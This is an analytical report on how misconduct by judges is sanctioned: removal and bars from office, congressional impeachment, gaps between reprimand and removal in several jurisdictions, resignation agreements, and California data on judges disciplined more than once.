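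The fact that a judge was elected is still a good reason to require strong proof and to consider whether a suspension would be enough. It matters most when the alleged misconduct is close to a disagreement with the judge's opinions, because a panel could otherwise use discipline to remove someone voters chose for those opinions. It matters much less when the judge has lied or has abused people appearing in court.

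### What removal takes away

A removed judge often loses more than the rest of the term. Many states also bar the judge from future judicial office, either automatically or by a separate order, as happened to Hoffman. The bar matters especially for a temporary judge like Ruzumna in Washington, who can petition to return. One court could stop calling him without removing him, but removal keeps him out of the other courts too.

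The bar on returning to the bench can be the main reason to remove a judge who has already left or soon will. At least 12 of the 110 judges in Gray's study were former judges. In November 2026, Alaska's commission recommended removing Romano DiBenedetto, a former judge in Nome, and removal might keep him from ever returning to the bench, according to The Nome Nugget's *Commission recommends former judge DiBenedetto to be removed from office* (2026).

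Draper's case is similar in practice. His removal was due to take effect after 30 days, and his term was ending in early January anyway. If he left on schedule, the decision would shorten his time in office by less than a month and would mainly affect what he can do next.

Under California's constitution, a removed judge cannot hold judicial office or receive work from the state's courts, and may not practise law until the state supreme court decides otherwise. The American Bar Association would leave the law licence to a separate decision on the facts, which is fairer. Lying under oath makes someone unfit for both jobs, but a judge who is rude from the bench might still be an honest lawyer. Automatic suspension also affects people very unevenly. A 45-year-old judge could lose two ways of earning a living, while a town justice who was never a lawyer would be unaffected by the suspension.

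Some states automatically remove a judge after a final conviction for certain crimes, so no one has to choose a sanction. California suspends the judge without salary until the conviction is final. The California Commission on Judicial Performance's *Pending Cases* reports that the commission did this to Judge Jeffrey Ferguson in April 2025, just after a jury convicted him of murdering his wife.

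Nevada's judicial discipline commission voted 7–0 to suspend Michele Fiore, a justice of the peace in Pahrump, without pay for the rest of her term and to bar her permanently from judicial office. Together, these sanctions have nearly the same effect on Fiore as removal. Focal News' *Nevada Judicial Discipline Commission Removes Pahrump Judge Michele Fiore Without Pay* reported the decision on December 1, 2026, and its headline calls the suspension a removal.

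The commission's reasoning is more open to question. It relied on the appearance of impropriety created by Fiore's federal conviction for wire fraud, for which President Donald Trump had pardoned her in 2025. But it dismissed two counts about her handling of donations for insufficient evidence. The permanent bar therefore rests on the conviction's effect on public confidence. A jury's verdict is a serious basis for discipline, but a lifetime bar would be easier to defend if the commission had also found for itself that she mishandled the money.

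Massachusetts courts cannot remove a judge, so in the case of Judge Paul Sushchyk, the state's Commission on Judicial Conduct instead recommended a public censure, payment of its costs and an indefinite unpaid suspension. The suspension would last for "a reasonable time" so that the governor and legislature could consider whether he should keep his office.

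## Impeachment, and systems with few steps before removal

Massachusetts leaves removal to elected politicians, as most states did before they had conduct commissions. The United States still does the same with federal judges, who hold office "during good Behaviour", which in practice means for life. Only Congress can remove them, and only by impeachment.

### How Congress removes a judge

Any member of the House of Representatives can introduce a resolution to impeach a judge. The House normally sends it to its Judiciary Committee, which can investigate and draft articles of impeachment, each setting out a charge. The House can adopt an article by a simple majority. Impeachment is like an indictment, so the judge stays in office and is still paid.

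The Senate then holds a trial, where members of the House act as prosecutors. The vice president or the Senate's president pro tempore presides, according to EBSCO's *Impeachment of judges and the Supreme Court's Role*. In trials since the 1980s, a committee of senators heard the witnesses before the full Senate voted on each article. Conviction requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present and removes the judge immediately.

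A removed judge can still hold federal office again unless the Senate votes separately to disqualify them, which takes only a simple majority. The Senate has disqualified three judges, most recently Thomas Porteous in 2010. It removed Alcee Hastings in 1989 on charges of perjury and conspiring to solicit a bribe but did not disqualify him, and Florida voters elected him to the House in 1992.

The House has impeached 15 federal judges since 1803, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Impeachments of Federal Judges*. The Senate convicted eight and acquitted four, and the other three resigned before a verdict. Between 1980 and 2022, the Senate convicted four judges, while state disciplinary bodies removed about 470. The states have many times more judges, which accounts for much of the difference.

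Short of removal, the judges on a federal judicial council can reprimand a colleague privately or publicly, temporarily stop assigning the colleague new cases, and order an apology or training, according to NPR's report *Federal judges face scrutiny after alleged misconduct in 3 states* (Michigan Public, 2026). They cannot suspend a judge without pay, because the Constitution forbids reducing a federal judge's salary.

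### States where the legislature must act

In 2002 Gray listed five states where judicial discipline could not end in removal: Maine, Massachusetts, Tennessee, Vermont and West Virginia. Judges there could lose office only through impeachment or address, a formal vote by the legislature for a judge's removal, without a trial. In Massachusetts, the legislature addresses the governor, who needs the consent of an elected council to remove the judge.

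Six states lack disciplinary removal by the National Center for State Courts' 2025 count, one more than Gray's five. Another state may have joined the list since Gray's survey, or the two surveys may have classified a borderline state differently.

Judges in these states can still receive milder sanctions, such as West Virginia's one-year suspensions.

### Impeachment and disciplinary removal compared

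| | Impeachment of a federal judge | Disciplinary removal in a typical state |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The House charges and the Senate tries | A conduct commission and usually the highest court |
| Standard | "Treason, bribery, or other high crimes and misdemeanors" | A test set by the court, such as "truly egregious" misconduct |
| Proof | Whatever each senator finds sufficient | Usually clear and convincing evidence |
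| Reasons | None required | A written decision |
| Speed | About six months from House vote to conviction (median), plus the earlier inquiry | About ten months from published charges to removal in Robert Draper's case |
| Lesser outcomes | None: a judge who is not convicted stays | Reprimand, censure and, in most states, suspension |

The time between a House impeachment and a Senate conviction understates how long removal takes, because the long delays tend to come before the House votes. The Senate convicted Halsted Ritter 46 days after the House impeached him in 1936, and Hastings after almost 15 months. A jury convicted Harry Claiborne, a Nevada judge, of tax offences in 1984. He went to prison in 1986 and kept receiving his salary until the Senate removed him that October. California, by contrast, stopped Judge Jeffrey Ferguson's salary as soon as a jury had convicted him of murder.

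The lack of written reasons matters more than the delay. A senator can vote to convict without explaining which facts were proved or why they justify removal, so a later judge has little precedent to rely on. A removed judge also cannot appeal. The US Supreme Court held in *Nixon v. United States* (1993) that courts cannot review how the Senate conducts an impeachment trial.

States that have both impeachment and judicial discipline seem to prefer discipline. North Carolina had only impeachment until 1973, when it gave its supreme court power to censure and remove judges. *What Gets Judges in Trouble* (Crowell, 2015) reports that the legislature no longer used impeachment against judges.

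### Three judges accused of misconduct

NPR's June 2026 report covers three federal judges, and the most serious case was in Atlanta. A law clerk had reported that a district judge was having sex with a uniformed police officer in chambers, during working hours and within earshot of staff. On September 29, 2025, the circuit's chief judge asked the district judge to respond. The district judge called the allegations "outrageous" and "baseless" and implied that the clerk was retaliating for criticism at work.

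A special committee interviewed six former clerks, checked security footage and tested whether sound carried from similar chambers. The judge admitted on October 10 that the denials had been false, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *House Republicans Seek Information on Federal Judge Eleanor Ross's Judicial Misconduct* (2026). The affair had lasted about two years. The officer held a high rank in a police department involved in many of the court's cases, and only "happenstance" had kept those cases from the judge. The committee also found that the judge had attended a district attorney's campaign event.

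The circuit's judicial council issued a private reprimand. The judge agreed to write letters of apology to the six clerks, never to serve as chief judge, and to stay off the judiciary's national committees indefinitely. A panel of seven judges upheld this in May 2026 in the Committee on Judicial Conduct and Disability's *In re Judicial Complaint* (2026). The panel accepted the council's reasons for leniency: the judge had corrected the lies, was unlikely to repeat the misconduct, and had an otherwise exemplary record. The decision doesn't name the judge, but news organisations identified her as Eleanor Ross.

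That is a very mild sanction for lying to investigators. David Ruzumna lost his post in Washington state after lying about a $10 parking discount. Ross's lie also cast blame on an employee who had told the truth. Unlike Ruzumna, she retracted her lie, and she did so within two weeks. But the special committee thought it highly likely that she knew by then that her first falsehood "had been or would soon be exposed", which makes the retraction weaker evidence of honesty.

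The council could have reprimanded Ross publicly and stopped assigning her cases, so a shortage of sanctions does not explain the result either. The special committee said it had considered a public reprimand. Publicity would have been especially useful here because lawyers with cases against the police department had an obvious interest in knowing.

The other two cases are less serious, and a state court might have considered a short suspension. Ryan Nelson, an appeals court judge in Idaho, allegedly grabbed another motorist's glasses and stamped on them in an argument over parking. He pleaded not guilty to misdemeanour charges, and his lawyer said Nelson had apologised at once and offered to pay. Thomas Ludington, a district judge in Michigan, pleaded no contest to a misdemeanour after a drunk-driving arrest. He later pleaded not guilty to violating his probation by missing required tests.

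Ludington took paid leave in February 2026. By July, according to Fix the Court (2026), a group that campaigns for more open courts, its complaint against him had been under consideration for about five months. The Ninth Circuit's *Judicial Conduct and Disability Complaint Number 26‑90153* (2026) announced that the chief justice had transferred Nelson's case to the Fourth Circuit, in a different part of the country, at the request of Nelson's own chief judge. The transfer at least keeps close colleagues from deciding his case.

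### For and against removal by legislators

Two Georgia Republicans filed resolutions to impeach Ross in June 2026. The best argument for them is that judges had been too lenient with one of their own. Broyde (2026) argues in *Why an Atlanta-based federal judge’s misconduct became Congress’ business* that life tenure depends on "good Behaviour", which must mean more than avoiding a criminal conviction. In his view, a judge who used chambers this way and misled an inquiry had broken that condition. Congress is also the only body outside the judiciary that can act on such misconduct.

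Former judges have defended the courts' own system. Diane Wood, who retired from a federal appeals court, said she saw nothing that cast doubt on the integrity of the panel's decision. Deanell Reece Tacha, a former chief judge, pointed out that Ross's chief judge had quickly opened an investigation and had later questioned whether her first apologies were adequate, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Misconduct Cases Bring Extra Scrutiny to Strained Courts* (2026). Ross then sent the clerks a second letter. These are good signs about the investigation, but they don't show that the sanction was severe enough.

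The main argument against legislative removal is that politicians may judge the judge's politics instead of the misconduct. The first conviction, of John Pickering in 1804, came on a 19–7 party-line vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other Senate Cases*. Bloomberg Government's *Democratic Lawmakers Stay Mum on Georgia Judge’s Misconduct* (2026) reported that Republicans pressed for removal in Ross's case while congressional Democrats were largely silent. On September 1, House Republicans were still asking the judiciary for information about her.

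The danger is much greater when a complaint is about a judge's rulings. On November 4, 2025, Representative Brandon Gill introduced a resolution to impeach James Boasberg, the chief district judge in Washington, D.C., with 11 co-sponsors. Republicans allege that Boasberg approved orders barring phone companies from telling lawmakers that a prosecutor had subpoenaed their records, according to Particle.news' *Cruz Leads Senate Push Urging House to Impeach Judges Boasberg and Boardman*. A state conduct commission would normally dismiss a complaint like this as a claim of legal error unless there was evidence of bad faith.

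Congress has been reluctant to impeach. By mid-January 2026 the House speaker had declined to begin proceedings, according to The Federalist's *46 House Republicans Help Democrats Defeat Measure Defunding Activist Judges Boasberg, Boardman* (2026). The House also defeated a measure to cut court funding, which was aimed at Boasberg and another judge whom Republicans wanted to impeach. PolicySoup's bill tracker page, *H. Res. 858 (119th)*, lists Gill's resolution as still in committee.

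Luther (2026) sorts past impeachments by offence in *Impeachment*, written testimony for a Senate hearing on "rogue judges". The judges he lists under abuse of official power include Samuel Chase, James Peck, Charles Swayne and George English. The Senate acquitted the first three and dismissed the case against English after he resigned in 1926. Conviction requires a two-thirds vote, so it is hard for one party to remove a judge alone. But a failed impeachment can still put pressure on judges, because defending against it takes time and money and other judges see what an unpopular ruling may bring.

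Broyde accepts this limit and wants Congress to stay out of disputes over rulings and interpretation. His distinction is workable because legislators have a much stronger basis for acting when investigators have already established personal misconduct, as they did with Ross, than when legislators would first have to decide that a judge misread the law.

### What happens when the middle is missing

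A system with few sanctions between a mild rebuke and removal may punish serious misconduct too lightly because removal seems excessive, or it may remove judges who deserved a lesser sanction. Canada's government cited both risks in arguing for a 2023 reform of discipline for federally appointed judges.

Until then, the Canadian Judicial Council's only formal sanction was to recommend that a judge be removed. It could also send letters expressing concern, and a judge could agree to counselling or training. The government argued that some misconduct might therefore go without an adequate sanction, while other judges might face a full public inquiry into their removal over much less serious misconduct.

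The reform, Bill C-9, lets a three-member review panel that includes a layperson impose sanctions itself. It can issue an expression of concern, a warning or a reprimand, each in private or in public, and it can order an apology, counselling or a course. The panel needs the judge's consent to take any other action, unless it considers that action equivalent to one of these measures. If removal might be justified, the case goes to a separate five-member panel. Parliament still has the final say on removal, and it has never removed a federally appointed judge.

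Canada has added only the milder sanctions short of removal. Its list does not include unpaid suspension, so it still has no fitting sanction for a judge whose misconduct is too serious for a reprimand but not serious enough for removal. Federal judges in the United States are in much the same position.

North Carolina is a better test, because it added suspension in 2007 after decades with only censure and removal. Two traffic-ticket cases there suggest that suspension can replace removal. In 1978 the state supreme court removed a judge who had taken about 50 traffic cases off the calendar and later dismissed them without telling the prosecutor. In 2012 it suspended another judge for 75 days for adding at least 82 tickets of friends and church members to her docket and then dismissing or postponing them without hearing evidence. The cases differ in that the first judge had taken money from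 some defendants and did not always pass it on, while the second cooperated and admitted her errors. The second judge had, however, ignored an earlier private warning.

Suspension did not clearly make removal rarer. According to Crowell, the court removed five judges for misconduct in the 34 years before 2007 and three more between 2007 and 2010. It had suspended only two judges by early 2015, and it removed one of them later that year in a second case. The same reform let the commission issue public reprimands, and it used this milder sanction far more often, issuing 17 before it lost that power in 2013. With so few cases, chance could explain much of this pattern.

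The power to suspend judges let the court set a stricter rule. In 2008 it held that wilful misconduct requires a sanction more severe than censure. Before 2007, the only such sanction was removal, so the same rule would have required removing every judge who committed wilful misconduct.

The clearest example of excess is Ukraine's dismissal of Oleksandr Volkov, a supreme court judge. Parliament removed him in 2010 for "breach of oath", after he was accused of reviewing decisions made by a relative and breaking procedural rules in some commercial cases. In *Oleksandr Volkov v. Ukraine* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights found that the bodies deciding his case were not impartial, that members of parliament had cast absent colleagues' votes, and that Ukrainian law did not define "breach of oath" clearly enough.

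The court also said that Ukrainian law left little room for a proportionate response, because the only sanctions were a reprimand, a lower professional grade and dismissal. It told Ukraine to reinstate Volkov. But the judgment is weak evidence that the lack of intermediate sanctions caused his dismissal. A parliament willing to vote on behalf of absent members might have dismissed him even if the law had offered more sanctions short of dismissal.

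A gap probably leads to excess where removal is easy and to leniency where it is hard. In Ukraine, a simple majority of parliament could dismiss a judge on a vague charge. Removing a US federal judge takes two-thirds of the Senate, so a judge whose misconduct falls in the gap will usually stay. Pickering is a partial exception. The charges against him included mental instability. California today could retire a judge for such an illness without any finding of fault, but impeachment was the only option Congress had.

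New York has no suspension either, but removal there requires only a commission's decision and, if the judge asks for review, the agreement of the state's highest court. This makes an excessive sanction more plausible in New York than in Congress.

California's public sanctions are hardly more varied than Ukraine's were and leave the same gap, but its commission rarely removes judges. The commission has to meet a high standard of proof and publish its reasons, and a judge can ask the state supreme court to review a removal.

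## Resignation agreements in place of discipline

Judges who face removal often leave office first. Under a resignation agreement, the judge resigns and the commission ends the case or accepts a milder sanction. An agreement can take an unfit judge off the bench months before a contested case would finish, but it can also end the case before anyone has established what the judge did.

### What an agreement contains

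In California, settlement talks can start before formal charges, and the judge can initiate them. The California Commission on Judicial Performance can accept the proposed terms, reject them or send them back for changes. Its agreement with Michael Carrozzo, a Santa Barbara judge, provided that he would be treated as having admitted nothing if the commission rejected the deal. Few judges would put an admission in writing without that protection.

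Agreements differ most in what the judge admits and what the public learns, as four examples show.

| Judge | Departure | Admission | Return to the bench | Public sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theodore Abrams, Arizona | Resigned in January 2011, the month of the agreement | Broke the conduct code, and the conduct warranted removal | Permanently barred | Censure |
| Michael Carrozzo, California | Agreed in April 2025 to resign that September | All the stated facts and violations | Barred from judicial work in California | Censure |
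| Justin Haenlein, Colorado | Resigned in April 2025 | Four rule violations | No bar in the order | Censure |
| Sherri Eisenpress, New York | Agreed in January 2026 to leave that April | None | Promised never to be a judge in New York again | None |

Eisenpress, a trial judge in Rockland County, was accused of hearing cases despite conflicts of interest. RCBizJournal reports that her agreement included no decision on the merits and no admission. She waived confidentiality, so the terms are public, and the commission can reopen the case if she breaks them, according to Monsey Scoop's *Rockland Supreme Court Justice to Step Down* (2026).

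The power to reopen a case is weaker if the judge has admitted nothing. If Eisenpress seeks office in ten years, the commission will have to prove old allegations with witnesses who may have forgotten the details or moved away. Carrozzo's agreement is easier to enforce because the commission already has his signed statement that the facts are true. If he tries to work as a judge in California, it can revive every charge.

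### Why jurisdiction decides the bargaining

The judge's bargaining position depends on what the commission could do without an agreement. The judge has little reason to admit anything if resigning ends the case, but gains much less by resigning early if the commission can still censure and bar a former judge.

*Continuing disciplinary jurisdiction over former judges* (Gray, 2019) reports that most states let a discipline case continue after the judge leaves office. In 2018, about 15 former judges received public sanctions, and states formally removed two more who had already left office. But Illinois dismisses the complaint when a judge leaves, though it can apparently be refiled if the judge returns. Nebraska's commission decided in 2007 that its power to investigate a "judge" did not cover someone who had left and declined to sit again.

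California's commission can censure a former judge and bar them from court appointments, but it cannot remove them. Gray recounts that in 2001 the commission removed a judge for malingering, then learned that the governor had received his resignation the day before the removal. The commission had to change the removal to a censure and a bar.

New York can remove a judge who has already resigned. In *Matter of Backal* (1995), a judge who had been involved with a drug dealer and money launderer argued that resigning and promising not to return should be enough. The state's highest court removed her anyway, because only removal made her ineligible to serve again and it did not want judges to avoid the consequences of misconduct "by racing to resign". New York law requires court administrators to tell the commission within five days when a judge under investigation resigns, according to FindLaw's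 *Resignation not to divest commission or court of appeals of jurisdiction*.

In early 2026, Georgia had still not settled whether a judge can be disciplined after resigning. In *Inquiry concerning Judge Gerald Johnson* (2023), the state's supreme court held that a judge's resignation had made a request for his removal moot. *Ga. Panel Eyes Alternative Discipline Against Resigned Judge* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the commission's investigative panel later asked to pursue lesser sanctions against another judge who had resigned. If the court refuses, any Georgia judge will be able to end a disciplinary case by resigning.

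A commission that has the power to continue a case after a judge resigns need not always use it. Michigan's supreme court has listed three considerations: how likely the judge is to win office again, how grave the misconduct was, and how much public confidence depends on an official rebuke. Iowa's supreme court took a shorter route with a magistrate who had advertised paid weddings with photographs of himself in his robes. After he resigned, it ruled that he had broken the code but imposed no sanction. The ruling gave other judges guidance without requiring the court to decide how severely to discipline someone who had already left office.

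### Cases dropped in Florida

Florida's commission dropped three cases in 2025 after the judges left. It dropped the last in November, days after Judge Gennusa resigned. *Ethics Case Dropped After Fla. State Judge Steps Down* (Sawicki, 2025) describes accusations that Gennusa had improperly held people in contempt and handcuffed an alleged crime victim. In one incident, she allegedly held a mother of three in contempt at a truancy hearing, according to Abusive Discretion, a website about judicial misconduct.

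Abusive Discretion's *Florida judge Gary Farmer's misconduct charges dropped after resignation* (2025) reports that the commission ended Farmer's case in September after he resigned and promised not to seek judicial office or senior judge status. In January, the commission had dropped charges against Jeff Ashton, who was accused of shouting at lawyers. ClickOrlando's *With Jeff Ashton out of office, Florida commission drops conduct charges* (2025) reports that he made a similar promise. Ashton had already lost his re-election, so the promise was his only concession.

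Dismissing a disciplinary case can be sensible when a judge is accused of rudeness and will not return to the bench. It is harder to defend in Gennusa's case, because the people she held in contempt had an interest in knowing whether she had abused her power. They cannot learn this from a dismissal, which also does not clear her if the accusations were wrong.

### How often judges leave this way

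According to Gray, about 625 judges left office or died with complaints pending in the 1990s. That figure is an upper limit on this kind of bargaining, since it includes judges who died, judges who lost elections and presumably many who faced only weak complaints. She found only 19 public resignation agreements from 1990 through 2001, so if many of the 625 did make deals, the public almost never saw the terms.

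Public agreements have since become more common, rising from ten nationwide in 2004 (Gray, 2005, *18 Judges Removed in 2004*) to 15 in 2023.

In New York, 28 judges resigned under investigation in 2025, according to the state commission's 2026 annual report, as reported in Abusive Discretion's *NY judicial conduct commission releases 2025 annual report* (2026). Fifteen of them made agreements in which they publicly promised never to return to office. The other 13 resigned before the commission had settled whether they would leave permanently, and it says it will resume its investigation if any of them seeks office again. Powelson (2026), in *Complaints against NY judges hit all-time high*, counts 20 resignations, probably leaving out judges who resigned after the commission had authorised formal charges.

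Resignation by agreement has become New York's main alternative to removal. The commission recorded 159 permanent resignations from 1978 through 2025, nearly as many as its removals, according to its administrator's budget testimony, *Statement of Robert H. Tembeckjian* (Tembeckjian, 2026). Its 25 public decisions in 2025 were 15 resignations, seven censures and three admonitions, with no removals.

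The 13 resignations without a promise carry the risk that a judge will return to the bench. ABA Journal's *Judge resigns for second time after he's accused of staging fake proceeding* describes a New York judge who resigned over that accusation, later accepted reappointment to the bench in Lackawanna, and had to resign again when the old matter resurfaced. Oklahoma reduces this risk by disqualifying judges who resign while under investigation, according to the National Center for State Courts. That protects the public without a negotiated promise, but it is harsh on a judge who resigns for other reasons while a weak complaint is pending.

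California's commission closed five cases without discipline in 2024 because the judge had left office, and none in 2025. The yearly number has ranged from zero to five since 2016, so the drop could be chance. The commission's discipline of people who have already left office is better evidence of a change in policy. It disciplined five former judges and two former court commissioners in 2025, after doing so only once in the previous three years, the Daily Journal reports. One of them, the appeals court justice William Murray, had retired nearly four years earlier. Randall Miller, a lawyer who represented Murray and two of the others, said a judge's retirement now has "far less value" in negotiations.

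### Michael Carrozzo

Carrozzo joined the Santa Barbara court in 2014 and was its presiding judge in 2019 and 2020. During those years he pursued an insurance claim for Sara Eklund, a court secretary whom he later married. California judges may not practise law, but he wrote to the insurer on "Attorney at Law" letterhead and told it to deal only with him. He also phoned the insurer as her representative.

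The California Commission on Judicial Performance filed charges against Carrozzo in December 2024. Its *Decision and Order Imposing Severe Public Censure and Bar Pursuant to Stipulation* (2025) records that he conceded ten acts of wilful misconduct and nine less serious violations. Some of his statements to investigators were also false, and he knew or should have known it. He agreed to a severe public censure and a lifetime bar, and gave up any right to further review. His resignation would take effect on September 9, 2025, almost five months after the censure.

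The commission reasoned that Carrozzo's departure "effectively reaches the same resolution as removal" without the delay of further proceedings. But the agreement allowed more delay than necessary. Carrozzo could keep hearing cases until June 2, more than six weeks after the censure. Anyone who came before him in May had a judge who had just admitted serious dishonesty. He then used accrued leave until September, so he presumably kept his salary.

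But a contested removal would probably have taken longer. The parties said proceedings could not finish before September 9. Robert Draper's case took about ten months from published charges to removal, and at that pace Carrozzo's would have ended in October. The agreement took him off the bench about four months sooner than that, unless the commission would have suspended him in the meantime. The commission could have pressed for an earlier date, but he might not have accepted it.

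The bigger difference is that removal in California also suspends a judge's right to practise law. Carrozzo's agreement has no such restriction, and it provides for referral to the State Bar, which regulates lawyers, only if he tries to work as a judge again. The omission is odd because his most serious misconduct was pretending he was entitled to practise law. The State Bar could still act on the published admissions, but the agreement does not require anyone to ask it to.

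The agreement's main strength is that those admissions are public. The judge's lawyer told the Santa Barbara Independent that sometimes the right thing for a judge's family and court is "to move on", but readers can compare that account with a 40-page decision whose facts the judge accepted.

The commission reached a similar agreement with Israel Claustro, an Orange County judge who resigned in January 2026 and pleaded guilty to felony mail fraud committed before he became a judge. In March he accepted a censure and a permanent bar, according to the Daily Journal's *A former Orange County judge was publicly censured* (2026). Because he had already left the bench, the agreement's purpose was to put the censure on record and keep him from returning.

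### When someone else must approve the terms

A judge may want to avoid a hearing to escape embarrassment, and the commission may want to avoid one to save money. Someone independent therefore needs to check that the terms of their agreement also protect the public.

Colorado's new disciplinary panel tried to do this in its first public case. District judge Justin Haenlein had exchanged sexual messages with a former client and given her legal advice after he joined the bench. He then presided over her felony drug case without disclosing their relationship. In October 2022 she texted him, asking him to release her boyfriend from jail. Two days later he did, without requiring any money, although other judges had set bonds of $7,500 and $10,000.

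Haenlein and the commission agreed that he would resign and accept a censure. The panel first ordered the commission to file formal charges, which the panel could use as a benchmark for the deal. Colorado Politics' *Northeast Colorado judge inappropriately aided friend in multiple cases, discipline officials say* (2025) reports that the commission's lawyer expected the charges to "largely mirror" the agreed facts. That made them a poor benchmark, because the commission had already negotiated the deal when it wrote them.

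In *Motion to Vacate Status Conference*, Haenlein's lawyer, Beller (2025), argued that the resignation limited the panel to dismissing the case or imposing a reprimand or censure. The panel accepted the agreed censure in July 2025. But the Colorado Independent Judicial Discipline Adjudicative Board's *Order Regarding Public Censure* (2025) states that the parties cannot limit the panel's powers by agreement and warns that it may reject future deals.

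The censure of former judge Haenlein was mostly a warning for later cases. Censure was the harshest sanction available for a former judge, according to Colorado Politics' *Discipline panel censures ex-Northeast Colorado judge for misconduct* (2025). But Colorado's supreme court had censured and barred a resigned appeals judge in 2019, and the panel did not explain why Haenlein's order contained no bar.

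The panel also did not decide the most serious question, which was whether Haenlein released the boyfriend as a favour. The commission said the release was objectively inappropriate. Haenlein said it was reasonable, that he did not remember the text and that it had not influenced him. A short hearing on this question would have been worth the delay, because a censure after resignation was lenient if he had done a favour, and otherwise he deserved to have the suspicion removed.

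The revised text of the Colorado Commission on Judicial Discipline's *Rule 37* gives panels a clearer test. The judge must admit misconduct, the parties must give reasons for the agreement, and the panel can reject a sanction that is "manifestly excessive or insufficient" in relation to those reasons. This is a useful check on leniency, but it would not require the parties to resolve a disputed fact, such as why the boyfriend was released.

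Arizona's supreme court went further in a 2011 sexual harassment case. Theodore Abrams, a Tucson city judge, had pursued an assistant public defender who appeared in his court, sending her at least 85 text messages and at least 28 voicemails. After she refused him, he attacked her competence and honesty in open court. He resigned the day before the city council's vote to remove him took effect, and agreed to a censure and a permanent bar from judicial office.

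The court reviewed the agreement on its own initiative and approved it. It then considered whether Abrams should also lose his right to practise law. He proposed a reprimand and probation, but the court suspended him from practice for two years. Because there had been no hearing, the court made its own findings from the existing record, which included an investigator's report and the voicemails. Pelander's opinion for the court, *In the Matter of Honorable Theodore Abrams*, concluded that Abrams knew his advances were unwelcome, although he had not expressly admitted it.

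The court's approach would have fixed the main weakness in Carrozzo's agreement. It also shows that a settlement need not prevent findings if the commission has collected good evidence first.

### What a faster ending costs

The best argument for agreements is that they spare witnesses. Had Abrams contested the charges, the young lawyer he harassed might have had to testify about obscene messages from a judge and face questions about her own conduct. Arizona's State Bar objected that by cooperating Abrams had limited the record and spared himself a public hearing. The court still gave him credit for cooperating, because the victims had avoided a long and embarrassing process and the commission could have investigated further before it settled.

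The most serious drawback of these agreements is the lack of findings, and a detailed public admission largely makes up for it. A commission should insist on one when the misconduct affected people's liberty or safety, or when the judge might seek office in another state. An agreement without an admission is easier to justify if the evidence is weak, since the commission might lose the case. But such an agreement can also push out a judge who has a good defence and cannot afford to present it.

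A late departure date can preserve a judge's salary and pension, as the rejected deal with Jacqueline McVay in Arizona would have done. An unusual safeguard in Nebraska bars a judge who has official notice of a complaint from retiring under the state's judicial pension law until the court resolves the matter.

It is reasonable to let a judge keep a pension in exchange for leaving the bench quickly, but not to let the judge stay on the bench to protect that pension. In June 2025 William Hohauser, a judge in Nassau County, New York, agreed to resign at the end of December. Abusive Discretion (2025) reports that he had been charged with making offensive comments to prosecutors and court staff, even after an earlier caution. Unless he stopped hearing cases at once, the same prosecutors could have had to appear before him for another six months. Resignation agreements should include immediate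 leave as a standard term, unpaid if the judge will accept it. Missouri's supreme court was right to refuse Matthew Thornhill's proposal to serve 18 more months on the bench before resigning.

A resignation is also worth less when the judge is about to leave anyway. Rosie Speedlin Gonzalez, a Texas judge who had handcuffed a defence lawyer in her courtroom, had already lost her March primary and was suspended without pay when she agreed in April 2026 to resign and never run again. A special prosecutor moved to drop the criminal charges against her the same day, according to ABA Journal's *Charges dropped against Texas handcuffing judge after she agrees to resign*. If the prosecutor dropped the charges in exchange for her resignation, she gave up very little.

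Agreements can also treat judges unequally, because a judge who contests the charges risks removal, while another who did something similar can resign without any finding. Walter Jones, the Canandaigua town justice, contested the charges and was removed. Hohauser, who also faced charges over offensive remarks after an earlier caution, resigned without a removal on his record.

Fighting also had advantages for Jones. He kept his office until October 2026, almost two and a half years after the incidents, and had the chance to clear his name. Some difference in treatment is acceptable, since a judge who settles saves witnesses and the commission time. The difference becomes unfair when the judge who settles escapes any public account of the misconduct. A commission can prevent that by requiring as much detail in an agreement as in a contested decision, and by explaining why it accepted the resignation.

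## Whether milder sanctions prevent repeat misconduct

Most judicial discipline begins with a mild sanction. A commission that sends a private letter or publishes a reprimand expects the judge to stop, and can impose a harsher sanction if the judge doesn't. Mild sanctions could work by correcting the judge concerned or by deterring others. Their effect also depends on treating similar cases alike, since judges can't take a warning from sanctions they can't predict. There is little direct evidence on any of this, and nearly all the figures on repeat discipline come from California.

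### Judges who are disciplined again

The Commission on Judicial Performance's *Summary of Discipline Statistics 1990–1999* (2016) covers 499 cases, from advisory letters to removals. In 191 of them (38%), the judge already had a disciplinary record, sometimes from before 1990.

That percentage comes from looking back at the judges who got into trouble again. A proper test would follow every judge after a first sanction and count how many received another. The commission did not do this, but its figures allow a rough estimate, because each judge can have only one first sanction, one second sanction and so on.

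| Sanction | Cases, 1990–1999 | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's first | 308 | |
| Second | 114 | 37% |
| Third | 43 | 38% |
| Fourth | 18 | 42% |
| Fifth or later | 16 | Not comparable |

Roughly 37% of judges who received one sanction later received a second, assuming the commission was about equally active over the years. The risk of another sanction did not fall after the second or third. The estimate is crude because some of the second sanctions followed a first one in the 1980s, and some judges first sanctioned in the 1990s received their second after the study ended.

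For comparison, the commission disciplined about 3.1% of judges each year. If it had picked them at random, a judge would have had about a 27% chance of discipline over ten years. Judges with a record therefore seem more likely than their colleagues to be disciplined, but how much more depends on how long they stayed on the bench.

None of this proves that the first sanction failed, because more of these judges might have repeated their misconduct without it. A commission may also watch a judge with a record more closely, or punish a lapse that it would overlook in someone else. The study does not record whether the later misconduct resembled the earlier kind, or even whether it happened after the earlier sanction.

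In the following decade, the share of repeat offenders rose to about 55%, according to ABA Journal's *California Stats Show Elected Judges Disciplined More Often than Appointed Judges*. Laurie Levenson, a law professor, said that with repeat offenders "the bells should go off", because repeat offenses point to a problem with the oversight as well as with the judges.

The rise in the repeat share looks less alarming in absolute numbers. The commission's second study counted 790 cases against trial judges from 1990 to 2009, with 496 in the first decade and about 294 in the second. Cases involving judges with a record fell from about 190 in the first decade to roughly 160 in the second. The repeat share rose because first-time cases fell much further, from about 300 to 130.

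Green (2012), in *Private warnings to state judges down by half*, reported that discipline became less frequent in the second decade of the 1990-2009 study period. The commission may have become less willing to send a first letter. Gray (2012), in *Report analyzes discipline of California trial judges, 1990-2009*, points to the 1999 *Oberholzer* ruling, which held that advisory letters were a form of discipline and not, as the commission had maintained, only informal action. The timing of the ruling fits this explanation, but according to the study, its data can't explain the decline.

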